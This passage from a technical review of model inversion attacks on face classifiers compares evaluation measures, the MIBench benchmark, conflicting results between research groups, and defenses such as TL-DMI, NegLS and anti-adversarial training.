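Ho and colleagues suggest that these defenses make false matches less likely to transfer to the evaluation classifier. With TL-DMI, for example, the target's early layers stay frozen, while the evaluation classifier trains all its layers on the private photographs. The two networks then have less in common, so fewer of the patterns that fool one will fool the other. The classifier's score falls, even if the number of real likenesses hardly changes. With TL-DMI, the classifier misses 57% of the images that Gemini accepts, compared with 10% without a defense.

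The scorers also have different tasks. The classifier has to pick one person out of 530, while Gemini and the participants only decide whether a face matches four photographs. A face with the right sex, age and hair color may be close enough to match many people's photographs, but not close enough for the classifier to pick the right person. This could help explain why participants accepted 63% of the NegLS reconstructions when the classifier recognized only 17%.

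Gemini's known errors vary between models, so its scores cannot simply be corrected for them. It wrongly accepted 22.9% of the rejected images in the agreement test, but only 10.5% of all the images from the NegLS model.

### Distances, distributions and single photographs

Many studies also report the average feature distance between the reconstructions and the nearest private photographs of the target. If the features come from the evaluation classifier, this measure shares that classifier's biases. Using FaceNet features makes the measure more independent, but researchers have not agreed on a distance at which a face becomes recognizable. An average can also hide a few very close matches among many failures.

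FID compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of private photographs. It summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_p \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_p - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_p)^{1/2}\big)$$

where r stands for the reconstructions and p for the private photographs. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike. The formula contains no identities, so swapping all the reconstructions of person 12 with those of person 40 would leave FID unchanged.

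FID can also differ between attacks that recover the same photographs. In an example from Li, Bai and colleagues' *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (2025), two attacks recover the same four photographs, but one also produces duplicates, and its FID is 27.5 instead of 18.3. In the paper's experiments on UMDFaces, another face dataset, PPA had an attack accuracy of 97.7% against a VGG16 model and 54.0% against AlexNet, an older network, but its FID was slightly better for AlexNet (45.6 compared with 48.4).

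Li, Bai and colleagues want to know how many individual training photographs an attack recovers. This matters most when a class does not represent a single person. In a disease classifier, for example, a particular patient's scan would reveal private information, while a typical image of the disease may not. Attack accuracy and average distance do not distinguish an attack that recovers one photograph per class from one that recovers them all.

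Their alternative, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS), assigns each reconstruction to the most similar training photograph. Let $S_i$ be the set of distances from photograph i to the reconstructions assigned to it. One version of the score is

$$\text{DDCS}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,S_i \neq \varnothing} \frac{1}{\min S_i + c}$$

where n is the number of training photographs and c is a constant that keeps the terms from becoming too large. Photographs without a match add nothing. The other version uses the average distance in place of the smallest.

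By this method, most of the training photographs had no match even under PPA. Coverage, a separate measure of how much of the training set the reconstructions represent, was only 0.32 on the VGG16 model, even though attack accuracy was 97.7%. Li, Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to produce more varied faces. Coverage rose to 0.39 and DDCS also improved, while attack accuracy stayed the same.

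DDCS also has weaknesses. It matches every reconstruction to some photograph, however poor the likeness, and that photograph may show someone other than the attacker's target. Adding images can never lower the version of the score based on the smallest distance, so comparisons are fair only between attacks that produce the same number of images.

In their work on NegLS, Struppek and colleagues trained a new classifier on the reconstructions and tested it on the real private photographs. A pattern that merely fools the target model is unlikely to help the new classifier classify real photographs, so this test should be less prone to false positives. However, it measures what a network can learn from the reconstructions, not whether a person would recognize anyone in them.

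### An adversarially trained evaluator

Ordinary classifiers rely partly on patterns that help predict identity but are too faint for people to notice. Smith and colleagues argue that this can make an attack look more or less successful than it is. If the target relies on such patterns, the attack may reproduce them, and an ordinary evaluator may accept a face that no person would recognize. If the target instead relies on visible facial structure, the attack may recover that structure, but the evaluator may give it too little weight.

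They therefore scored the same reconstructions with a second Inception-v3, adversarially trained to rely on features that survive small pixel changes, and treated neither evaluator as ground truth. The second evaluator's test accuracy on FaceScrub is 93.3%, compared with 96.9% for the usual one.

Under the usual evaluator, standard PPA had an attack accuracy of 82.3% against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub and 43.0% against the target with the stronger form of adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore looks like a defense that lowers attack accuracy by 39 points. Under the robust evaluator, it raises attack accuracy by 44 points, from 46.3% to 90.1%.

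The FaceNet distances do not fully support either result. The average distance to the private photographs was 0.85 for reconstructions from the adversarially trained target and 0.81 for those from the undefended one, so the first set was slightly less accurate by this measure. The robust evaluator may be biased toward the adversarially trained target, because Smith and colleagues trained both the evaluator and that target on FaceScrub with the same method and the same limit on pixel changes. False matches could transfer between them, as they can between two ordinary networks.

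The disagreement also depends on the dataset. For the ResNet-152 models trained on CelebA, the two evaluators' scores were within 6 points of each other on every model without adversarial training, and the undefended model scored slightly higher under the robust evaluator.

TL-DMI also scores much better under the robust evaluator than it did under Gemini. On FaceScrub, standard PPA scored 13.1% against TL-DMI and 46.3% without a defense, a relative reduction of 72%. FaceNet distances also indicate protection, at 1.09 with TL-DMI and 0.81 without it. These models differ from those that Ho and colleagues tested, but TL-DMI provides substantial protection by two measures based on face recognition networks, compared with little or none in the evaluations by Gemini and people.

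### Whether the breaks survive a change of scorer

The stronger attacks also improve accuracy under the robust evaluator, so their gains do not come only from producing patterns that fool the usual one. Changing PPA's loss and step size raised attack accuracy under the robust evaluator from 6.9% to 47.6% against NegLS and from 23.2% to 65.5% against Trap-MID. Accuracy also rose against every other defense in the comparison and against the undefended model, where it went from 46.3% to 76.4%.

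The next table shows how many points each ResNet-152 model trained on FaceScrub scored below the undefended one. "Best" means the highest score among the three versions of PPA, chosen separately for each model and evaluator.

| Training | Usual evaluator, standard PPA | Usual evaluator, best | Robust evaluator, standard PPA | Robust evaluator, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MID | 43 | 38 | 24 | 40 |
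| BiDO | 7 | 9 | −3 | 11 |
| TL-DMI | 67 | 51 | 33 | 43 |
| RoLSS | 35 | 34 | −1 | 18 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 48 | 48 | 11 | 30 |
| MIDRE | 37 | 27 | 12 | 21 |
| Trap-MID | 42 | 10 | 23 | 11 |
| NegLS | 72 | 28 | 39 | 29 |
| Mixup | 34 | 6 | 13 | 5 |

The stronger attacks reduce the advantage of NegLS, Trap-MID and Mixup under both evaluators. For the other six defenses, the robust evaluator shows a larger advantage under the best attack than under standard PPA. TL-DMI's advantage, for instance, falls by 16 points under the usual evaluator but rises by 9 under the robust one. Only the usual evaluator therefore supports the claim that a weak attack inflated TL-DMI's measured benefit.

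The evaluators' estimates of a defense's advantage are also closer together when the attack is stronger. They differ by 10 to 37 points under standard PPA, but by about 2 points or less under the best attack for MID, BiDO, Trap-MID, NegLS and Mixup. For the two versions of RoLSS, they still differ by 16 and 18 points. Weak attacks may leave many partly reconstructed faces that different networks classify differently.

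The results for DenseNet-169 on FaceScrub are similar, with NegLS rising from 13.8% to 60.4% under the robust evaluator. With the same architecture on CelebA, the usual evaluator may have missed a leak. The best attack on BiDO scored 16.1% under the usual evaluator but 42.7% under the robust one, and BiDO's advantage over the undefended model fell from 51 points to 33.

Both evaluators are Inception networks trained on the same private photographs, so both could accept some of the same false matches. Smith and colleagues did not show the new reconstructions to people or to a language model. However, the drop in FaceNet distance for NegLS provides a separate check.

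## Benchmarks with common settings

In October and November 2026, two groups published tests of standard PPA against ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. Both groups tested many of the same defenses and scored the reconstructions with an Inception-v3 model, but they disagree about which defenses resist the attack.

| Training | Test accuracy, Smith and colleagues | PPA | Test accuracy, Zhang, Lan and colleagues | PPA |
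|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.4% | 85.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 92.5% | 49.4% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 93.1% | 70.4% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 90.6% | 23.3% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 94.6% | 10.9% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 91.7% | 25.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 92.2% | 16.0% |

Trap-MID is much harder to attack than BiDO in the first paper but much easier in the second. The undefended models differ by less than 4 points, so the reversal probably comes more from the defended models than from the attack.

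Smith and colleagues attacked only 100 of the 530 people, but that choice cannot explain gaps of 26 points for BiDO and 30 points for Trap-MID. Picking 100 people at random would give a standard error of at most 5 points, even if the attack either always succeeded or always failed for a given person.

Defense strength matters more. The Mixup models used mixing strengths of 0.4 and 2.5. The first MIDRE model's test accuracy was 0.2 points below its undefended counterpart's, while the second's was 5.8 points below, possibly because its training erased more of each face. The BiDO results are harder to explain because the two models have almost the same test accuracy. But BiDO requires setting two weights and choosing between two measures of dependence, so the models may still have been trained quite differently. The photographs may also have differed, since Zhang, Lan and colleagues cropped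 them around the center, while Smith and colleagues used a version of FaceScrub from the data-sharing site Kaggle.

The groups also chose their settings differently. Zhang, Lan and colleagues took the settings for existing defenses from the original papers but chose Mixup's strength on this same dataset and architecture. That gave Mixup an advantage, though probably a small one, since a strength of 2.0 also beat every other defense they tested. Smith and colleagues kept the more private of two Trap-MID variants for each dataset. On FaceScrub, that variant had fainter triggers and put more weight on them, which could explain its lower score.

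On CelebA, however, the variant they kept used Trap-MID's standard settings, and the disagreement was even larger. PPA scored 9.2% against their model and 53.9% against the other paper's. Part of this gap comes from a weaker attack, since PPA also scored 27 points lower against their undefended model than against the other paper's. Chance in training may account for much of the rest. Liu and Chen found that Trap-MID models trained from different starting points can differ by tens of points, and keeping the more private of two models favors one that did well by chance.

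In a third set of results, Torp and colleagues also measured 40.1% for Trap-MID on FaceScrub, and 78.0% for BiDO. This agreement does not independently confirm the results from Smith and colleagues, because Smith's group obtained most of its defended models, including Trap-MID, from Torp's group.

### The design of MIBench

Such disagreements date back to GMI, the first GAN-based attack. Qiu and colleagues point out that GMI originally scored 28%, 44% and 46% on three CelebA classifiers, but the KED-MI paper reported 21%, 32% and 31% for it in the same setup, and the PLG-MI paper reported 21%, 31% and 29%. Lower scores for an existing attack make a new one look better by comparison.

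MIBench, a benchmark first posted in October 2024, replaces separate implementations with one toolbox of four modules. The data module crops and resizes the photographs, splits them into training, validation and test sets, and trains the classifiers. The defense module adds defenses to that training. All defended models start from the same pre-trained network, which removes one source of difference between them. The attack module divides every attack into the same stages: training a GAN if the attack needs one, choosing starting codes, optimizing them and, for some attacks, selecting the final images.

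The evaluation module computes nine measures: top-1 and top-5 attack accuracy, the feature distance between the reconstructions and the private photographs under both the evaluation classifier and FaceNet, FID, and four measures of how well the reconstructions cover the variety of each person's photographs.

MIBench includes 12 attacks. Early versions had four defenses (MID, BiDO, NegLS and TL-DMI), and a later one added Purifier, SSD and TTS, the variant of RoLSS. The private images come from FaceScrub or CelebA and the public ones usually from FFHQ or MetFaces, at 64 by 64 or 224 by 224 pixels. MIBench also includes a test on dog breeds.

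### How the ranking of attacks changes

The main comparison tests attacks on undefended FaceScrub classifiers, with FFHQ as the public data and five reconstructions per person. Qiu and colleagues left out VMI and RLB-MI, which take one to three hours per person.

| Attack | Attacker sees | 64 × 64 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | Weights | 99.8% | 92.6% |
| PPA | Weights | 84.4% | 91.3% |
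| IF-GMI | Weights | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | Weights | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| LOMMA with GMI | Weights | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| KED-MI | Weights | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| MIRROR, white-box version | Weights | 31.1% | 34.8% |
| GMI | Weights | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| LOKT | Labels | 83.4% | 32.8% |
| MIRROR, black-box version | Scores | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| C2FMI | Scores | 26.3% | 41.4% |

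LOKT is the best of the last four attacks at the lower resolution and the worst at the higher one. Every attack that uses a pretrained StyleGAN scores higher at 224 pixels, while all but one of those that train their own GAN score lower. Qiu and colleagues likewise attribute the change to the generators. But the two settings also use different evaluation classifiers and different target models, an IR152 with 98.2% test accuracy at the lower resolution and a ResNet-152 with 92.2% at the higher one.

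Other combinations at 224 pixels reorder even the three leading attacks:

| Private data | Public data | Target model | PPA | PLG-MI | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-152 | 91.3% | 92.6% | 81.5% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | MaxViT | 52.2% | 32.2% | 40.8% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | ResNet-152 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| CelebA | MetFaces (artworks) | ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 12.6% | 93.4% |
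| Stanford Dogs | AFHQ (dogs) | ResNet-152 | 90.6% | 21.6% | 94.7% |

PLG-MI does best in the first row and worst in three of the others. Its generator learns from the public images alone, and MetFaces has only 1,336 of them, all from artworks. IF-GMI does almost as well after the switch to artworks, but its score there comes from an evaluation classifier. In a similar test, Gemini accepted hardly any of IF-GMI's reconstructions.

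A common protocol also has to set details that help some attacks more than others. In MIBench's low-resolution tests, PPA scored 43.3% with the 50 optimization steps its designers chose and 84.4% with 600. The ranking uses the higher score. With the lower one, PPA would have ranked next to KED-MI.

The best loss also depends on the rest of the attack. On the undefended high-resolution FaceScrub model, PPA scored 91.3% with its own Poincaré loss and 76.9% with cross-entropy, the worst of the four losses Qiu and colleagues tried. When they added three student models, as in LOMMA, PPA scored 90.1% with the Poincaré loss and 94.6% with cross-entropy, which was now narrowly the best of the four. They did not repeat the comparison on defended models, where changing the loss matters most.

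People ranked the attacks differently than the evaluation classifier did. Qiu and colleagues showed 160 participants five private photographs of a person and asked them to pick the three most similar reconstructions. Participants chose PPA's images 56% of the time, white-box MIRROR's 49%, IF-GMI's 42% and PLG-MI's 33%. No other attack reached 10%. PLG-MI probably did worse because its images were less realistic, with an FID of 118 compared with 46 for PPA. The task only compares attacks with one another, so the images people chose may not be good likenesses. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, describes MIBench as a standardized benchmark. It says that no single measure establishes inversion and recommends reporting likeness, attack success and the model's usefulness together.

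### Do defenses fail on accurate models?

MIBench's most striking result concerns defenses that change training. Qiu and colleagues ran PPA against high-resolution ResNet-152 models, using the first 100 people in FaceScrub to save time. They tested each defense at two settings, both shown in the table.

| Training | Test accuracy | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.5% | 97.2% |
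| MID | 96.7%, 95.6% | 100%, 99.0% |
| BiDO | 98.0%, 97.4% | 98.6%, 96.8% |
| NegLS | 96.7%, 96.4% | 97.1%, 94.9% |
| TL-DMI | 97.6%, 97.5% | 99.4%, 98.2% |
| TTS | 95.9%, 96.8% | 86.1%, 85.7% |

They conclude that all the training-time defenses "become invalid even with the recommended parameters". The table supports this for the particular MID, BiDO and TL-DMI models tested. PPA reconstructed nearly every identity, so no better attack is needed to show that these models leak.

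TTS is an exception, with attack accuracy 11 points below the undefended model's, but its row may not be comparable with the others. The TTS reconstructions were less than half as far from the private photographs as the undefended model's when measured in the evaluation classifier's features, but further away when measured in FaceNet's. A different evaluation classifier for that row would explain the contradiction.

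The NegLS result provides little evidence about the published defense, because Qiu and colleagues set the smoothing factor to −0.005 and −0.01, while its designers used −0.05. With 530 classes, a factor of −0.005 makes the label for the right person about 1.005 instead of 1.05. Weak smoothing does not fully explain the poor performance, though, because NegLS also did unexpectedly poorly in MIBench's low-resolution tests, where the factor was −0.05.

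Qiu and colleagues suspected that their classifiers were too accurate for the defenses to work. In the supplement to their paper, they checked this by repeating the PPA test for MID, BiDO and TL-DMI on less accurate models, with defense settings also used in the main test.

| Training | More accurate models: test accuracy | PPA | Less accurate models: test accuracy | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 68.6% |
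| MID | 96.7% | 100% | 88.2% | 56.8% |
| BiDO | 98.0% | 98.6% | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| TL-DMI | 97.6% | 99.4% | 89.2% | 31.6% |

At the same settings, TL-DMI's benefit rises from zero to 37 points. MID gains 12 points and BiDO gains 10, perhaps partly because their test accuracy is lower.

For NegLS, Qiu and colleagues followed the designers' settings and stopped training the undefended model early, which left it slightly less accurate than the defended one (86.1% versus 86.9% test accuracy). PPA scored 82.6% against the undefended model and 32.0% against the NegLS model. NegLS therefore also works against standard PPA in their toolbox when the smoothing is strong and the model is less accurate.

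They infer from these tests that leakage depends strongly on a model's accuracy, and that current defenses cannot reduce it without making the model worse. In a separate experiment on ResNet-152 models of varying accuracy, most attacks worked better against the more accurate ones. Some link is to be expected, because an attack can recover little about a face from a classifier that has learned little about it.

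Test accuracy does not determine how well an attack does, even within MIBench. PPA scores 91.3% against an undefended ResNet-152 in the ranking of attacks and 68.6% against another in the supplement, though both models have a test accuracy of 92.2%. Its score against the less accurate model in the NegLS test falls between these two. MaxViT is more accurate than the ResNet-152 in the ranking, yet PPA scores 39 points lower against it.

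Results from other groups are no more consistent. PPA scored 89.7% against an undefended model that Struppek and colleagues stopped training early, at just under 92% test accuracy, but only 63.4% against an undefended model that Torp and colleagues stopped at 91.7%. Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 with Mixup to 97.8% test accuracy, slightly higher than its undefended counterpart, and PPA scored only 17.2% against it. High test accuracy therefore does not guarantee that standard PPA will succeed, though a different attack might do far better against that model.

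The 100-person subset is another possible explanation. If Qiu and colleagues also trained the classifiers on only those people, the classifiers had an easier task, which would explain why the undefended model reached 98.5%. High attack accuracy would also be easier to reach if the evaluation classifier had to choose among 100 people instead of 530, because a rough likeness that matches several of 530 people may match only one of 100. Repeating the test on all 530 people, with the usual strength of NegLS, would separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of the subset and the NegLS strength.

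### Common settings are also fixed settings

A shared toolbox can remove accidental differences between papers. If two groups use MIBench's data splits, crops and evaluation classifiers, a gap between their results must come from the models or the attack. Designers of a new defense also don't have to reimplement a dozen attacks, a step where errors are easy to make. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2023) released trained target and evaluation models along with the code for *Model Inversion Attack ToolBox*, so other researchers can attack exactly the same networks.

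Common settings are not necessarily right for every defense. MIBench assigns each attack a fixed loss, such as the Poincaré loss for PPA and cross-entropy for GMI. If a defense stalls the Poincaré loss, every laboratory that uses the toolbox will reproduce PPA's low score, even if the attack would succeed with a different loss. Designers who know the benchmark's standard attacks in advance can also tune a defense until those attacks fail.

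High scores from such a benchmark are therefore more conclusive than low ones. PPA's 99% score against a MID model shows that the model leaks, but its 32% score against a NegLS model may greatly understate the leak, as standard PPA's score did in Smith and colleagues' tests.

MIBench's modular design makes adaptive attacks easier to build, because a researcher can replace the loss without changing the generator or the scoring. But MIBench doesn't require anyone to build them. A benchmark could require the designers of each defense to submit their strongest attack on it, and then run every submitted attack against every defense. Each defense's result would be the highest score of any attack against it, and adding new attacks could never lower this score.

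Code from two of the other groups comes closer to this. Torp and colleagues released the code for their comparison of seven defenses under three attacks, on three architectures and three datasets. Smith and colleagues released code for their modified attacks and both of their evaluation classifiers, organized so that others can apply them to new defenses. They used the original implementations of attacks and defenses where they could, whereas MIBench reimplements everything in one framework. Using the original code keeps a defense closer to what its designers intended, but leaves in incidental differences that a common framework would remove.

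Trained models are at least as useful to share as code. To find out why the two papers of late 2026 disagree, someone could run each group's attack code on both groups' BiDO and Trap-MID models. The disagreement would come from how each group trained its defenses if the scores depended on whose models were attacked, and from the attack or the scoring if they depended on whose code was run.

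## Adversarial robustness as a predictor of leakage

To survive better attacks, a defense has to change what the classifier learns about faces, not just how easily one search can extract it. MID, BiDO and TL-DMI are all based on the view that a model leaks because its inner layers or outputs depend too closely on the training images. MID and BiDO penalize that dependence, and TL-DMI limits how many layers the private images can alter. Torp and colleagues tested this view in three experiments and proposed another explanation, that leakage depends on how well a model withstands tiny changes to its input.

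### Three tests of information dependency

BiDO measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For images X and the features $Z_j$ that layer j computes from them,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j) = \sum_{a,b} \operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_a(X),\, \psi_b(Z_j)\big)^2$$

The functions φ and ψ expand the images and the features into long lists of derived quantities, indexed by a and b. HSIC is high when the two lists vary together. If defenses worked by reducing dependence between the images and the features, effective defenses should have a low HSIC. Torp and colleagues measured HSIC after each of the four main blocks of ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub.

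| Training | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 | PPA attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 | 88.2% |
| MID | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 | 39.1% |
| BiDO | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 | 78.0% |
| TL-DMI | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 | 19.0% |
| NegLS | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 | 16.0% |
| BiDO, new weights | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 | 81.5% |

TL-DMI and NegLS cut attack accuracy the most and left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO slightly raised HSIC, even though it penalizes it. For the last row, Torp and colleagues weakened BiDO's penalty and dropped its reward for dependence on the label. HSIC then collapsed in the first three blocks, but PPA still succeeded 81.5% of the time.

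Lowering HSIC therefore does not protect a model, but the same row shows that HSIC measures information poorly. Each block receives only the output of the block before it, so the fourth block's output cannot contain more information about the image than the second's. HSIC nevertheless rises from 1.3 at the second block to 71.8 at the fourth. A defense that did remove information might still work.

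Torp and colleagues next tested memorization. They shuffled the training labels, so that the photographs in each class no longer had anything in common, and trained a ResNet-152 until it predicted the shuffled label for 99.6% of them. It could do this only by memorizing the photographs, and its test accuracy was 0.1%. In FaceNet's feature space, PPA's reconstructions were an average distance of 1.25 from the nearest photograph with the intended label, compared with 0.77 for a normally trained model. So memorization alone does not make PPA succeed. But PPA searches for a face typical of a class, and a shuffled class has none, so another attack might still recover individual photographs from such a model.

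In the third experiment, Torp and colleagues trained a single mask to find the most useful pixels across all images. They then deleted the other 97.8% of each photograph and trained a new model on what was left, about 1,100 pixels per photograph.

| ResNet-152 on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | PPA | IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.7% |
| Undefended, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
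| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |

Deleting the pixels gave hardly more protection than stopping the training early. Yet the deleted pixels would count as perfectly safe under some formal privacy guarantees. These guarantees set a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate of the training data, and no unbiased estimate of a pixel is possible if the pixel never influenced the model. The attacker gets around this by using outside knowledge from StyleGAN2, which has already learned what faces look like and can fill in the deleted pixels.

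Still, 1,100 pixels are about as many as in a picture 33 pixels square, and they were enough to identify people with 91% accuracy, so the model had learned a good deal about each face. The experiment shows that the share of pixels a model receives is a poor guide to how much it learns. It does not show that information is irrelevant, because a model with no information about someone's face cannot leak it. The full paper calls the older view "incorrect", but the abstract that Torp and colleagues published with the ICLR 2026 conference calls it "incomplete", and the three tests support the milder word.

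### Robust and non-robust features

Torp and colleagues took their alternative from research on adversarial examples, particularly a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and co-workers. A *feature* here is any pixel pattern that helps predict the class. A *robust* feature, such as the shape of a nose, still helps after someone has changed every pixel slightly in the most harmful way. A *non-robust* feature also helps on new photographs, but changes too small to see can make it indicate the wrong class. Classifiers normally learn both kinds. If a model recognizes person 12 mainly by non-robust features, an attacker can reproduce those features without producing a face anyone would recognize.

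To measure how far a model relies on non-robust features, Torp and colleagues computed its robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four adversarial attacks. An image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The budget ε limits how much the attacks may change any pixel. At the usual budget of 0.031, almost every model scored zero, so Torp and colleagues also used 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. With pixel values from 0 to 1, all three of these smaller budgets are less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

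Robust accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. At a budget of 0.031, one of AutoAttack's four attacks left a NegLS model with 78% accuracy, and another reduced its accuracy to zero.

The next table gives results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. Robust accuracy comes from 1,024 validation images, so it can slightly exceed test accuracy.

| Training | PPA attack accuracy | Test accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.0025 | Robust, ε = 0.0005 | Robust, ε = 0.00001 |
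|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 12.1% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

Less leakage goes with less robustness. Torp and colleagues put this into a regression on 18 models, covering these four kinds of training on two architectures and two datasets:

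$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{test}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

Here μ is the expected attack accuracy, $A_{\text{test}}$ is test accuracy and the other A terms are robust accuracies. The regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit) and an average error of 4 points. Test accuracy alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.49, and it added almost nothing once the regression included robust accuracy.

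Five coefficients can fit 18 models closely by chance. When IF-GMI, a stronger attack, replaced PPA, pseudo-R² fell to 0.84 and the coefficient for test accuracy became strongly negative, which would imply that more accurate models leak less. Torp and colleagues did not expect the relationship to hold for defenses that disrupt gradients. For NegLS and the two versions of RoLSS, adding robust accuracy to test accuracy barely improved the prediction (0.73 compared with 0.72).

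### Training a model to be fragile

A correlation does not show that non-robust features cause the protection, so Torp and colleagues built a training method that deliberately favors them. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small harmful changes. Anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT, teaches it to obey them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y')\Big]$$

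For a photograph x of person 12, the training picks another person y′ at random, say person 40. It finds a tiny change δ that pushes the model toward predicting "person 40", then trains the model to make that prediction for the changed photograph. The picture still looks like person 12 to a viewer, so the model can predict "person 40" only by relying on the faint pattern in δ. The first term keeps the model accurate on normal photographs, and λ, usually about 0.04, balances the two terms.

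Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to get the extra term. PPA's attack accuracy averaged 84% on the models without the term and 6.5% on those with it. Their main AT-AT model had a test accuracy of 93.9%, about 2 points below the undefended model.

The experiment shows that the extra term lowers PPA's score, but not how. The term could change what the model learns or merely disrupt the attack's search, as NegLS partly does. Adaptive attacks are the natural way to check, and AT-AT held up well against them. Smith and colleagues changed PPA's loss and step size, but neither version beat standard PPA's 5.8% against the FaceScrub ResNet-152, and IF-GMI reached only 7.1%. On the other three combinations of dataset and architecture, the best of the three PPA versions scored between 5.5% and 10.9%. No other defense with similar test accuracy resisted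 as well.

An outside group had less success with the method. Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained their own AT-AT models and attacked them with standard PPA. The attack scored 20.7% on FaceScrub and 33.6% on CelebA with ResNet-152, and 25.8% and 56.4% with DenseNet-121. The last figure is less than 9 points below the score for their undefended model. Their FaceScrub ResNet-152 was also less fragile than the original, with a robust accuracy of 30.4% at the smallest budget compared with 11.9%, so the training may have had less effect. But fragility at that budget cannot fully explain the leakage, because Smith and colleagues' DenseNet-169 on FaceScrub kept a robust accuracy of 74.4% and still leaked only 5.8%. Torp and colleagues report that accuracy can drop suddenly late in AT-AT training, so the settings and stopping point may matter a good deal.

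### Predicting leakage in other defenses

Smith and colleagues then tested whether robust accuracy also predicts leakage for defenses left out of the original regression. They applied the published coefficients to 32 models trained with NegLS, Trap-MID, RoLSS, RoLSS-SSF, MIDRE, Mixup or adversarial training at one of two strengths. The pseudo-R² was only 0.32.

They refitted the regression on 16 undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI models and used it to predict leakage from the same 32 held-out models. They did this four times, once for each combination of attack (standard PPA or the best of the three PPA versions) and evaluation classifier (the usual one or the adversarially trained one). The last two columns below show root-mean-square prediction errors, calculated from the published coefficients and scores.

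| Attack and evaluator | Pseudo-R², 16 fitted models | Pseudo-R², 32 held-out models | Error, 24 models without adversarial training | Error, 8 adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA, usual | 0.818 | 0.598 | 19 points | 46 points |
| Best of three, usual | 0.736 | 0.655 | 13 points | 34 points |
| Standard PPA, robust | 0.730 | 0.701 | 18 points | 12 points |
| Best of three, robust | 0.672 | 0.740 | 16 points | 14 points |

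Smith and colleagues emphasize the rise from 0.598 to 0.740 on held-out models. Better attacks reduced the typical prediction error for the other defenses from 19 points to 13 under the usual evaluator, which supports the idea that fixed attacks had hidden part of the relationship. But the robust evaluator helped mainly with the eight adversarially trained models, and it made predictions for the rest slightly worse once the attacks were strong.

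This matters because the robust evaluator may be biased toward adversarially trained models. The theory predicts that such models leak more than undefended ones, and a 2019 study by Felipe Mejia and co-workers found the same with low-resolution attacks. But FaceNet distances do not support this here. For ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, the closest reconstructions from any of the three PPA versions had an average distance from the private photographs of 0.71 for the undefended model, and 0.76 and 0.83 for the two adversarially trained ones.

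The coefficients are less stable than the fit. In the original regression, the coefficient was +4.4 for robust accuracy at the smallest budget and −0.2 for test accuracy. In the refit with the best attacks and the robust evaluator, they were −1.2 and +3.1. The two accuracies are nearly equal for most models, so a regression on 16 or 18 models cannot separate their effects. The original finding that test accuracy hardly matters therefore did not hold in the refit.

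The regression misses large differences in leakage between models with similar test and robust accuracy. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, TL-DMI and Trap-MID have test accuracies of 89.1% and 92.6%. Their robust accuracies are 84% and 86% at the smallest budget and zero at the two larger ones. Yet the best of the three PPA versions scores 45.9% against TL-DMI and 87.3% against Trap-MID. MIDRE and the undefended model are even more similar, within 2 points on test accuracy and all three robust accuracies, but the best attack scores 70.4% against MIDRE and 96.9% without a defense. Smith and colleagues expect stronger attacks to tighten the relationship. That may happen for MIDRE, but an attack on TL-DMI would have to be much better to match the score against Trap-MID.

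No one outside the original laboratory has reproduced the regression. The same three researchers wrote both papers, and the second fit reuses most of the MID, BiDO and TL-DMI models from the first.

### Gradients that the generator can follow

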